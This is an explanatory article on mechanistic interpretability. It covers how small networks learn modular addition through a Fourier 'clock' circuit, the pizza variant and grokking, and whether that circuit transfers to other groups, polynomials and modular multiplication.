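# Testing whether the modular-addition circuit transfers to other groups, modular polynomials and non-group operations

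## The modular-addition circuit and what it would mean for it to transfer

Modular addition is addition with wrap-around. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 10 + 3 is 1 on a twelve-hour clock. The operation has become a standard test problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to infer a trained neural network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity. Small networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and researchers understand their solution in unusual detail. The network places the numbers on circles and adds them as angles. Researchers call a mechanism like this a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts of a network that together perform an identifiable computation.

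The form of a circuit found for one operation may be specific to that operation. To test this, researchers keep the same set-up but train networks on other operations, such as multiplication modulo p or the composition of permutations, and look for the original mechanism inside them. If it keeps turning up, a finding from one small network probably holds for many others; otherwise, researchers have to investigate each network separately. The comparison requires an exact account of the original circuit and a little group theory, which describes what these operations have in common.

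### The task and grokking

The task can be written as a table with p rows and p columns, where the cell in row a and column b contains a + b modulo p. The network receives the symbols a and b and has to output the symbol in that cell. Each input symbol is a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers with a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 everywhere else, so the input doesn't encode that 4 comes after 3. The experimenter trains the network on some of the cells and tests it on the rest. A network that has just memorised its training cells can only guess the others.

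Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. The transformer has an embedding that turns each symbol into a vector of 128 learned numbers, an attention layer that mixes information from the two positions, and a layer of 512 neurons with the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%.

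This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, on small algorithmic datasets like this one, and found that smaller datasets needed more optimisation before the network generalised.

After identifying the final circuit, Nanda and colleagues measured how much of it earlier versions of the network contained. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The general circuit grew between passes 1,400 and 9,400, with no visible effect on the test loss. The test loss dropped only between pass 9,400 and about pass 14,000, while weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights) removed the memorising parts. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and with enough training data the delay between memorising and generalising disappeared. The survey *Understanding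 AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives this account and adds that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the generalising part of training into two stages, and weight decay acts in both.

Because of this delay, perfect training accuracy on another operation doesn't show that the network has a general circuit, and someone who inspects the network too early can miss a circuit that is still forming.

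### The Fourier circuit, step by step

The mechanism in these networks is called the Fourier circuit, after the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves. It uses a handful of frequencies, each a whole number k that sets an angle w = 2πk/p. Multiplying a number a by w gives the angle of its position on a circle. Because p times w is a whole number of turns, a and a + p land on the same point, as modular addition requires.

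The embedding carries out the opening step: it converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention layer and the neurons then combine these four numbers according to the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

What remains is to score every candidate answer c. These scores are the logits, and the candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer. The network computes

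cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constant, so the output weights can store them and this step is just a weighted sum. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means c is the right answer. If the network uses several frequencies, it adds up one such cosine for each.

Let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, with the single frequency k = 1, so w = 2π/7, or about 51 degrees. The embedding gives cos(3w) = −0.90 and sin(3w) = 0.43 for a, and cos(5w) = −0.22 and sin(5w) = −0.97 for b. Substituting these into the identities gives cos(8w) = 0.62 and sin(8w) = 0.78. These are the coordinates of the point at 51 degrees, which represents 1, the remainder when 3 + 5 = 8 is divided by 7. The logits are as follows.

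| Candidate c | Distance from the right answer | cos(w(a+b−c)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 2 | −0.22 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | −0.90 |

One frequency separates the right answer comfortably here. At p = 113 the right answer still scores highest, but the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), about 0.9985, which leaves a gap of only 0.0015. Choosing another frequency k changes which wrong answers come closest but does not widen the gap. At k = 14, for instance, the closest are those off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113.

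That is also why a second frequency helps. At k = 35 an answer that is off by 8 lands almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5, and the best of its 112 rivals, the answers off by 16, score about 2.59. The gap has gone from 0.0015 to 2.4. (A network could also magnify the tiny gap of a single frequency with very large weights, but weight decay works against large weights.)

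McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) turned this into a theorem in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. If a network draws its frequencies at random, the number it needs for a reasonably large gap grows only logarithmically with p. For p = 113, their bound implies that six random frequencies leave a gap above 0.6 with probability at least 0.9. They note that networks relying on one frequency exist, but that training rarely produces them.

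### How good the evidence for the circuit is

A formula that fits a network's outputs may still misdescribe the computation inside it, so Nanda and colleagues examined and intervened on both the network's parts and its outputs.

The embedding had appreciable weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of those. The neuron-to-logit matrix consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, with a residual under 0.55% of the matrix's size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variation.

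The interventions were ablations, which remove a component to see whether performance depends on it. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing. When they replaced the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This replacement discarded the roughly 5% of the variance in the logits that the formula had left unexplained, which should have raised the loss if the network had been doing something useful with it.

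The evidence is strongest for the embedding and the logits. It is weaker for the middle step, where the products arise, and later papers disagree about that step.

### Clock and pizza

The identities require products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), and a ReLU network has no direct way to multiply two inputs. A transformer can use attention, which multiplies quantities that depend on the inputs. To see what happens without this option, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. They concluded that the first used the mechanism of Nanda and colleagues, which they named the clock. For the second, they described a different algorithm, the pizza.

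A pizza network averages the two embedded points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of the two points is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The bracket depends only on the sum a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network gets the answer by working out which line the midpoint lies on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in. The factor in front can be negative, which would put the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, but the network needs only an absolute value to handle this, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The resulting logits, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), are the clock's logits times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

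In the example with p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, that factor is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.39. For 1 + 4, the factor is only 0.22, and the scores fall to 0.22 and 0.14. When two points lie opposite each other, which can happen if p is even, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and every candidate scores zero. This is another reason a pizza network needs several frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

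Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by restricting each network to some of its circles. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the network with ordinary attention got 100%. On the constant-attention network's isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

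"The Clock and the Pizza" also proposes two metrics for automatically telling pizza networks from clock networks. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in either input's embedding. It was 99% for the paper's pizza network and 33% for its clock network. Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

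He and colleagues show how a network can get products out of neurons that only add. They trained two-layer networks without attention at p = 23, mostly on the complete table. Each neuron settled on one frequency and on a phase φ, a shift of the wave along the number line, with input weights of the form cos(wj + φ) for symbol j and output weights of the form cos(wj + 2φ). Among the neurons that shared a frequency, the phases spread evenly around the circle. For the theory they replaced ReLU with squaring, and then a few lines of algebra are enough. Up to its overall scale, one neuron contributes to the logit of c

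( cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) )² · cos(wc + 2φ)

Most terms in this expansion are noise, but they cancel when averaged over evenly spread phases, leaving cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)). No single neuron computes this expression, which is the pizza formula with its leading factor squared.

### Whether the two are really different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the distinction between the clock and the pizza largely disappears. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron, before its activation function, computes roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), with one phase for each input. If the two phases agree, a group of such neurons represents only the sum of the two embedded points, which fills a disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are unrelated, the group represents both points separately, and the shape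 is a torus, the surface of a ring. A linear map flattens the torus into the disc. A clean clock, whose first layer already represents the angle of a + b on a circle, cannot arise under these conditions.

They then downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of first-layer neurons that shared a frequency, and both showed the disc. Across 703 trained networks per architecture, the phases of the two attention variants had almost the same distribution. The statistical distance between them was about 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.17 or more between either variant and the networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, which learned the torus.

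This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but weaker evidence that the whole networks are. All the differences remained statistically significant, and on gradient symmetricity the paper's tables give a distance of 0.78 between the two attention variants, which the authors label very strong. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks carry a second-order term of the kind the clock requires. Their claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" holds for a pure clock in the first layer and should not be extended further. The earlier paper by McCracken and colleagues, which also treats clock and pizza as versions of one algorithm, has the same two lead authors, so it is not independent support.

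In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a clock-style fit explains 0.81 of the variance in artificial logits made from the pizza formula, and a pizza-style fit explains the same share for artificial clock logits. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it, unless the other formula fits clearly worse. The paper's networks had distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, closer to the clock end than Zhong and colleagues' clock example. These values do not establish how the networks multiply, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that their side-by-side networks also score high on this measure.

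Clock and pizza look most like two ends of a range. Both accounts include circular embeddings, neurons that mostly keep to one frequency, and logits that peak where c = a + b, and these shared features are better established than the differences. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, though Zhong and colleagues did train some networks whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. A test of transfer works best if it looks for the shared features, because a network that lacks the clock's way of multiplying on a new operation may be missing only a detail that modular-addition networks can also lack.

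### The same circuit in the language of groups

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. It has an identity element, which changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The smallest group with more than one element is {0, 1} under addition modulo 2. Addition modulo n gives the cyclic group C_n, in which the identity is 0 and the inverse of 3 is n − 3. Cyclic groups are commutative, or abelian, meaning that a + b equals b + a. The smallest group that is not commutative consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different order from swapping the last two and then the first two.

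A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is a combined with b. For example, ρ(0) = 1 and ρ(1) = −1 form a 1 × 1 representation of C_2, since (−1)(−1) = 1 matches 1 + 1 = 0 in the group. Some representations are made of smaller ones placed along the diagonal, such as the 2 × 2 representation of C_2 with ρ(0) = diag(1, 1) and ρ(1) = diag(1, −1), which splits into two 1 × 1 representations. A representation that does not split is called irreducible, or an irrep. The character of a representation is the function that takes g to the trace of ρ(g), the sum of its diagonal entries.

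For C_3, let ρ(g) be the rotation of the plane by g times 120 degrees. Two rotations by 120 degrees make one by 240, and three return every point to its start, as in addition modulo 3. No line through the centre is kept in place by all the rotations, so this representation does not split if the matrices contain only real numbers. The matrix of a rotation by θ has cos θ twice on its diagonal, so its character is 2cos θ, which is largest at the identity, where θ = 0.

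*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) pointed out that the frequencies of modular addition are irreps of the cyclic group, so every step of the Fourier circuit can be restated without angles or sines. In C_p, rotation by wg, where w = 2πk/p, is an irrep for every k from 1 to p − 1. Its matrix entries are cos(wg) and ±sin(wg), the same numbers that appear in the embedding. Frequencies k and p − k describe the same rotations in opposite directions and count as one, which leaves three irreps for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113, besides the trivial one that sends every element to 1. The sum-of-angles identities are the rule for multiplying two rotation matrices. The character of "a combined with b combined with the inverse of c" is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the logit up to a factor of 2.

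Cosets give another way to interpret the same waves. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as {0, 3} in C_6. Shifting it by each element of the group produces its cosets, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, which divide the group into non-overlapping sets of equal size. An answer that lies in both {1, 4} and the even numbers {0, 2, 4} must be 4. In C_6 the wave with k = 2 takes the same value on 1 as on 4, so a neuron with that frequency responds identically to members of the same coset of {0, 3}.

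If p is prime, C_p has no subgroups except {0} and itself, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues instead use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency and therefore activate a neuron about equally. They interpret each frequency as narrowing the answer to one such set, and the network as finding the candidate that is in all of these sets. When they trained networks modulo 66, where exact cosets are available, the networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them.

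### What counts as transfer

These experiments test universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share underlying principles, but the details vary somewhat arbitrarily between networks.

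Results on modular addition alone count against the strong form. Chughtai et al. found that each network learns its own subset of the available irreps. He et al. trace this to the random starting weights. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned in phase outgrows the rest. A network trained on a new operation should therefore be compared with the circuit's general plan, rather than expected to use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

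A transfer test has three possible outcomes. The circuit may reappear with the same waves and logits, possibly after relabelling the inputs and outputs. It may change form. Rotations of the plane about one point commute, so they cannot fully represent a group in which the order of the elements matters, and a network that learns such a group needs other parts. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies larger matrices, a method called the representation circuit. In a rival proposal, the coset circuit, neurons detect which cosets the answer belongs to. Or the circuit may not form at all, because the network never gets beyond memorising or because it generalises by an unrelated method.

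Whether a researcher concludes that the circuit transfers depends partly on how they describe the original. The circuit cannot carry over intact to permutations if it is described as "add angles with sines and cosines", but it can if it is described as "multiply irreps and take the character". The second description transfers more easily because it is broader and includes less detail about any particular network, so a claim of transfer means little unless it specifies which description it uses.

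A network that fails on held-out pairs may be unable to learn the operation in this way, or it may have had too few examples or too little training time. The network of Nanda and colleagues had perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy for thousands of epochs before it generalised, and the outcome depended on weight decay and the amount of training data.

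## Choosing the operation, the training data and the architecture

To test whether the Fourier circuit transfers, a researcher chooses an operation, a fraction of its table to train on, and a network. A poor choice of any of these can determine the result before training starts. Some operations that look new are modular addition with the elements relabeled, so finding the circuit in them is unsurprising. Some combinations of network and training data fail even on these operations, and that failure can be mistaken for a failure of transfer.

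### Addition under other names

Relabelling an operation means renaming its first inputs, second inputs and outputs, each by its own one-to-one map. Because the inputs are one-hot, relabelling leaves the learning problem almost unchanged. The examples below use arithmetic modulo 97.

Subtraction modulo 97 becomes addition if the second input b is relabelled as 97 − b. For instance, 5 − 9 is −4, which is 93 modulo 97, and 5 + 88 is also 93.

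The operation 2a + b modulo 97 becomes ordinary modular addition if each first input a is relabelled as 2a. For a = 60 and b = 50, 60 is relabelled as 23, because 120 is 23 modulo 97, and 23 + 50 = 73. Direct calculation gives 170, which is also 73 modulo 97. The relabelling works because doubling is one-to-one modulo 97. Multiplying by 49 undoes it, since 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. It would not work modulo 96, where 0 and 48 both double to 0.

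The operation ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so adding 1 to both inputs and to the output turns it into multiplication. For a = 10 and b = 20, ab + a + b is 230, which is 36 modulo 97, and (a + 1)(b + 1) is 231, which is 37. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, use the same rewriting to find the counterpart of commutativity in each operation they study. The symbol 96 acts as zero, so if either input is 96, the answer is 96. Once that row and column are removed, replacing each shifted number with its discrete logarithm, its exponent as a power of a fixed base, turns the table into addition modulo 96.

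Power and colleagues had already pointed out that multiplication without zero is indistinguishable from addition modulo p − 1 for a network that receives only symbols. By the same argument, division should be as hard to learn as subtraction, and in their experiments the two needed about the same amount of data.

The polynomial a³ + ab, by contrast, cannot be relabelled as addition or multiplication. It factors as a(a² + b), but the second factor depends on a as well as b, and a relabelling has to rename b without regard to a. No other relabelling works either, because renaming never changes how often a symbol repeats within a column. Every column of a group table, including an addition table, contains each symbol exactly once. In a³ + ab, the column for b = 0 contains the cubes, and 1, 35 and 61 all have the cube 1 modulo 97. These repeats rule out every group table. They also rule out multiplication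 with zero included, where the only column with repeats consists entirely of zeros.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, shows how the Fourier circuit absorbs a relabelling. He writes down explicit weights for a two-layer network and an operation of the form F(f(a) + g(b)). The neuron with frequency k has these weights, up to scale:

- for the first input, cos(2πk·f(a)/p + φ)
- for the second input, cos(2πk·g(b)/p + φ′)
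- for candidate answer c, cos(2πk·F⁻¹(c)/p + φ + φ′)

These weights reduce to those for ordinary addition when f(a) = a, g(b) = b and F is left out. No part of the network has to calculate f, because the input weights are a lookup table with one entry per symbol and can store the wave's value at f(a) as easily as at a. Gromov reports that gradient descent finds approximately these weights.

His construction covers more than relabellings, because f and g need not be one-to-one. In a² + b², for example, the symbols a and −a receive the same weights. But the output map F must have an inverse. For (a + b)², his weights give the right answer only about half the time, because a nonzero square has two roots.

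### How far each operation is from addition

The table lists the variants roughly in order of how much of modular addition's structure they remove, and gives the prediction for each if the Fourier circuit transfers.

| Variant | Example | What it lacks | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled addition | a − b or 2a + b modulo 97 | The original names | The same circuit, with waves that look regular once the symbols are in the renamed order |
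| Other commutative groups | Pairs of numbers, the first added modulo 8 and the second modulo 12 | A single cycle through all elements | Sines and cosines again, with one angle for each part of the pair |
| Non-commutative groups | S_5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects | The rule ab = ba | No circuit made only of plane rotations; matrix irreps in their place |
| Polynomials | a² + b², a³ + ab | Usually the group law | Waves in f(a) and g(b) if the polynomial has the form F(f(a) + g(b)); otherwise no Fourier circuit |
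| Other tables without a group law | a/b for odd b and a − b for even b; random entries | A single group structure, or any rule at all | Parts of the circuit where parts of the table follow a group; only memorising if the entries are random |

The prediction is almost as firm for commutative groups as for relabelled addition. Every finite commutative group is a direct product of cyclic groups, and its irreps are rotations of the plane or signs (±1). For a product of two cyclic groups, whose elements are pairs, the logits should be cosines of u(a₁ + b₁ − c₁) + v(a₂ + b₂ − c₂), where u and v are the frequencies for the two parts of each pair. Multiplication modulo a prime, with zero excluded, is relabelled addition, so it does not belong in this row.

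For S_5, the prediction depends on how a researcher describes the modular-addition circuit, so they have to choose a description before looking at the results. The table uses the description in terms of irreducible representations (irreps), which leads to the representation circuit that Chughtai and colleagues propose for every finite group.

The prediction for polynomials follows the hypothesis in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) that a network will reach 100% test accuracy if the polynomial has the form F(f(a) + g(b)), where F need not be invertible. Multiplication of nonzero numbers fits this form, with discrete logarithms for f and g and the matching exponential for F. The paper supports the hypothesis with experiments but does not prove it. Gromov co-wrote the paper, so its agreement with his earlier construction is not independent evidence.

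The last row includes by far the most operations. Gromov counts p to the power p² possible tables for a given p, and nearly all of them are indistinguishable from random entries. No network can fill in the held-out cells of such a table, whatever circuit it forms. A test of transfer therefore needs a table that follows some rule, and the interesting question is how much of a group's structure that rule must keep for the circuit to transfer.

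The ordering is rough. The polynomial ab + a + b is much closer to addition than S_5 is, although its formula places it in a later row. It is safer to look for a relabelling before classifying the operation.

### What Power and colleagues tried

Power and colleagues covered most of this range in 2022, mainly by measuring accuracy. Modulo 97, they trained networks on

- a + b, a − b and a/b
- a/b for odd b, combined with a − b for even b
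- a² + b², a² + ab + b² and a² + ab + b² + a
- a³ + ab and a³ + ab² + b

The experiments in S_5 used the ordinary product ab and longer products such as aba. All the networks were two-layer transformers trained for up to 100,000 steps, and the results for each training fraction are averages over three runs.

Some of these operations did not generalise within the budget at any training fraction up to 95%. One was a³ + ab² + b, for which the networks had in effect memorised the training pairs. Gromov reports that a two-layer network without attention also fails to generalise on this polynomial, even when trained on more than 90% of the table. The mixture of division and subtraction did generalise, even though the network has to treat a in two different ways depending on b. This mixture is not a group operation either, so the lack of a group law is not enough to predict failure.

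The strength of the evidence from the failures depends on the step budget. In a separate run, on division with half the table and no weight decay, the same researchers saw almost no generalisation before 100,000 steps and near-perfect accuracy only at close to a million. Under the standard budget of 100,000 steps, they would have recorded that run as a failure, although division is just addition with the elements relabelled once zero is excluded. Their result for a³ + ab² + b is much stronger, since it held with weight decay and across all training fractions, but they tested it only up to 100,000 steps.

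### How much data a table holds

A group of order n (one with n elements) has only n² possible input pairs. The training fraction is the share of these pairs used for training, and the rest are used for testing.

| Group | Order | All pairs | Training pairs at 30% | Training pairs per first input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any group of order 20 | 20 | 400 | 120 | 6 |
| A_5, the even permutations of five objects | 60 | 3,600 | 1,080 | 18 |
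| C_97 | 97 | 9,409 | 2,823 | 29 |
| C_113 | 113 | 12,769 | 3,831 | 34 |
| S_5 | 120 | 14,400 | 4,320 | 36 |
| S_6 | 720 | 518,400 | 155,520 | 216 |

Small groups are attractive because a researcher can list all their irreps and subgroups by hand. But at order 20, a network trained on 30% of the table sees each first input with only six partners and has to infer the other fourteen results from those. Raising the fraction to 90% helps the network but leaves only 40 cells for testing, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. A failure at order 20 is therefore hard to interpret, and the same training fraction is not comparable across tables of different sizes.

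Chughtai and colleagues' choice of groups allows a cleaner comparison. C_118 and the dihedral group D_59 (the rotations and reflections of a regular 59-sided polygon) both have 118 elements, and so 13,924 pairs each, but only C_118 is commutative. A difference in results between them therefore cannot come from the size of the table. For their main network, on S_5, they trained on 40% of the pairs.

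Close to the minimum training fraction, small changes in the fraction have large effects on the time to generalisation. For S_5, Power and colleagues found that between 25% and 30% of the data, removing one percentage point raised the median time by 40 to 50%. If that rate holds, removing five points makes generalisation take five to eight times as long, which could easily exceed a fixed training budget. The minimum also depends on the training method. In the same experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. Gromov's networks generalised without regularisation, but regularisation and adaptive optimisers let them do so with less data.

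Power and colleagues noticed that commutative operations (those with ab = ba) tend to need less data than closely related non-commutative ones. They suspected that a transformer can learn a commutative operation easily by ignoring the positions of its inputs. At a training fraction of 30%, the chance that the training set contains a given pair or its mirror image is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so a network that treats the two orders alike has in effect been trained on about half the table.

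Even the modulus can matter. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that a network trained on 90% of the table for a³ + ab generalises modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113. A possible reason, which they don't discuss, is that 35³ = 1 modulo 97, so the pairs (a, b) and (35a, 61b) always have the same answer. Most pairs therefore fall into groups of three that share an answer. Modulo 59 and 113, only 1 has cube 1, so these groups don't exist.

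### When renamed addition fails

The clearest failure caused by the set-up is on 2a + b. Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers modulo 97 for up to 300,000 steps and averaged three runs. At a training fraction of 0.3, the networks learned a + b, a − b and multiplication, but reached only 3.1% test accuracy on 2a + b, where guessing gives about 1%. Accuracy on 2a + b was 9.0% at a fraction of 0.4, and the networks generalised from 0.5. The related operations 2a − b, 2a + 3b and 2a − 3b also failed at 0.3, with accuracies between 2.5% and 3.7%, but succeeded at 0.4.

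2a + b is addition with the first inputs renamed, but a researcher who had stopped at 0.3 would have concluded that the circuit does not transfer to it.

The embedding is the likely cause. Furuta and colleagues' network uses one embedding for both inputs, so the symbol 60 becomes the same vector whether it comes first or second. The network also has no positional embedding, which would add a different learned vector at each position. It can still treat the two inputs differently because its output is taken at the position of b, where the vector for b passes directly to the neurons and the vector for a arrives only through attention.

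Other researchers have chosen differently:

- Gromov, and Doshi and colleagues, give each input its own block of weights. In Doshi and colleagues' explicit solution, these blocks absorb the coefficients in sums such as 2a + 3b.
- Chughtai and colleagues use separate left and right embeddings in their network without attention, because they study groups in which order matters. They note that such a network could solve ab⁻¹, the general form of subtraction, just by permuting the right embedding.
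- Their transformer has one embedding for both inputs, plus learned positional embeddings. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, use the same combination, which lets their networks distinguish a − b from b − a.
- *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which both inputs share an embedding and then pass through separate weights.

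In principle, a model can compute addition with one function shared by both inputs. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) states that any finite commutative group has a single function φ such that φ(a) + φ(b) determines the answer. This also covers ab + a + b without its zero-like symbol, because renaming both inputs in the same way turns it into addition. It does not cover 2a + b, because swapping a and b leaves φ(a) + φ(b) unchanged but can change 2a + b. For example, 2·1 + 0 is 2, but 2·0 + 1 is 1.

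Furuta and colleagues did not train a version with separate embeddings, so the link between the shared embedding and the failure is only an inference, though a fairly strong one. If each input had its own randomly initialized embedding, the weights for a = 60 in training on 2a + b would play the same role as the weights for a = 23 in training on a + b, and nothing else would differ. The two operations would then be equally easy, averaged over random initializations and random training sets. In the actual networks, one succeeded at 0.3 and the other fell far short, so the sharing must be involved somehow.

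The argument does not establish whether sharing an embedding hinders 2a + b or helps a + b. Sharing could hinder 2a + b because its inputs need different frequencies. For a + b and a − b, both inputs need the same circles, and subtraction only requires reversing the direction of one of them. To compute cos(w(2a + b)), the network needs b on a circle with frequency k and a on one with frequency 2k. A linear map can rotate or reflect a circle, but it cannot double its frequency. A shared embedding would have to contain both circles for every symbol, or later layers would have to compute the one with frequency 2k, for instance through cos(2wa) = 2cos²(wa) − 1.

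The second possibility is that addition needs unusually little data, and 2a + b an ordinary amount, because each addition example also helps with its mirror image. A network with a shared embedding can use 5 + 9 to learn about 9 + 5, and 5 − 9 to learn about 9 − 5, but 2·5 + 9 has no such simple relation to 2·9 + 5.

Some of Furuta and colleagues' other runs show that sharing an embedding between the two inputs makes 2a + b harder to learn but not impossible. They took the embedding from a network trained on a + b, froze it, and trained the other layers on 2a + b. The network generalised from 30% of the table. It also did so when they instead froze the attention and neuron layers of an addition network and trained a new shared embedding and new output weights. A shared embedding can therefore represent what 2a + b requires, and 30% of the table is enough to find a solution from a good starting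 point. Their networks also learned a³ + 2b from scratch on 30% of the table, although the two inputs again need different functions. This is only weak evidence against the frequency explanation, because modulo 97 the rows for a, 35a and 61a are identical, so nearly every row appears three times in the table.

Researchers can guard against this kind of mistake with a control that needs little compute. Before testing a new operation, they train the same network, with the same training fraction and number of steps, on a + b and on a version that relabels the two inputs differently, such as 2a + b. If the relabelled version fails, the set-up cannot reliably find the Fourier circuit even where it certainly exists, so a failure on S_5 or on a polynomial under the same conditions is not yet evidence about transfer.

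## Modular multiplication and the choice of Fourier basis

Without zero, multiplication modulo a prime is addition with the numbers relabelled. Networks that learn it should therefore use the same Fourier circuit, but with waves that run through the numbers in a different order. A researcher who looks for waves in the usual order 1, 2, 3 and so on will not find them and may conclude that multiplication needs a different algorithm.

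### The discrete logarithm

Every prime p has at least one generator, a number g whose powers run through all the nonzero numbers modulo p. The discrete logarithm of x is the exponent k, between 0 and p − 2, for which g^k = x modulo p. For p = 7 and g = 3, the logarithms are:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 2 by 6 modulo 7 amounts to adding their base-3 logarithms, 2 and 3, to get 5. Both 3⁵ = 243 and 2 × 6 = 12 are 5 modulo 7. The logarithms wrap around at p − 1, which is 6 here, instead of p. For 4 × 5 they add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ = 27 is 6 modulo 7, the same as 20. Zero has no logarithm, because no power of 3 is a multiple of 7.

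A Fourier circuit can perform modular multiplication by using each number's discrete logarithm in place of the number itself. With w = 2πk/(p − 1), the embedding contains cos(w·log a) and sin(w·log a), and the logit of candidate c is cos(w(log a + log b − log c)). For 2 × 6 modulo 7 with k = 1, the correct answer, 5, has a logit of 1. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 4 and 1, have logits of 0.5 because their logarithms are next to that of 5.

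These waves are the multiplicative characters, the characters of the nonzero numbers under multiplication. The ordinary waves cos(2πja/p) and sin(2πja/p) come from the additive characters. To measure a network's spectrum, a researcher writes its weights as a sum of waves and records how much each frequency contributes. Either family can serve as the basis, and the result depends heavily on the choice.

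### A spectrum unlike that of addition

Furuta and colleagues measured Fourier components in the additive basis, with all 97 symbols, including zero, in ordinary order. Their addition networks had a few dominant frequencies. In their multiplication networks, both the embedding and the neuron-to-logit matrix used all frequencies about equally, with larger cosine than sine components.

They tracked the difference during training with two measures. Fourier Frequency Density is the share of cosine and sine components that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind. It fell when networks learned addition but stayed at 1.0 for multiplication. Fourier Coefficient Ratio compares the cosine with the sine at each frequency and is low when one dominates. It stayed high for addition but fell for multiplication at about the time the network generalised.

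They concluded that multiplication needs representations independent of those for addition. But they did not claim to know the algorithm, and suggested that it might carry over from addition, since attention and neuron layers taken from an addition network and frozen helped a new network learn multiplication.

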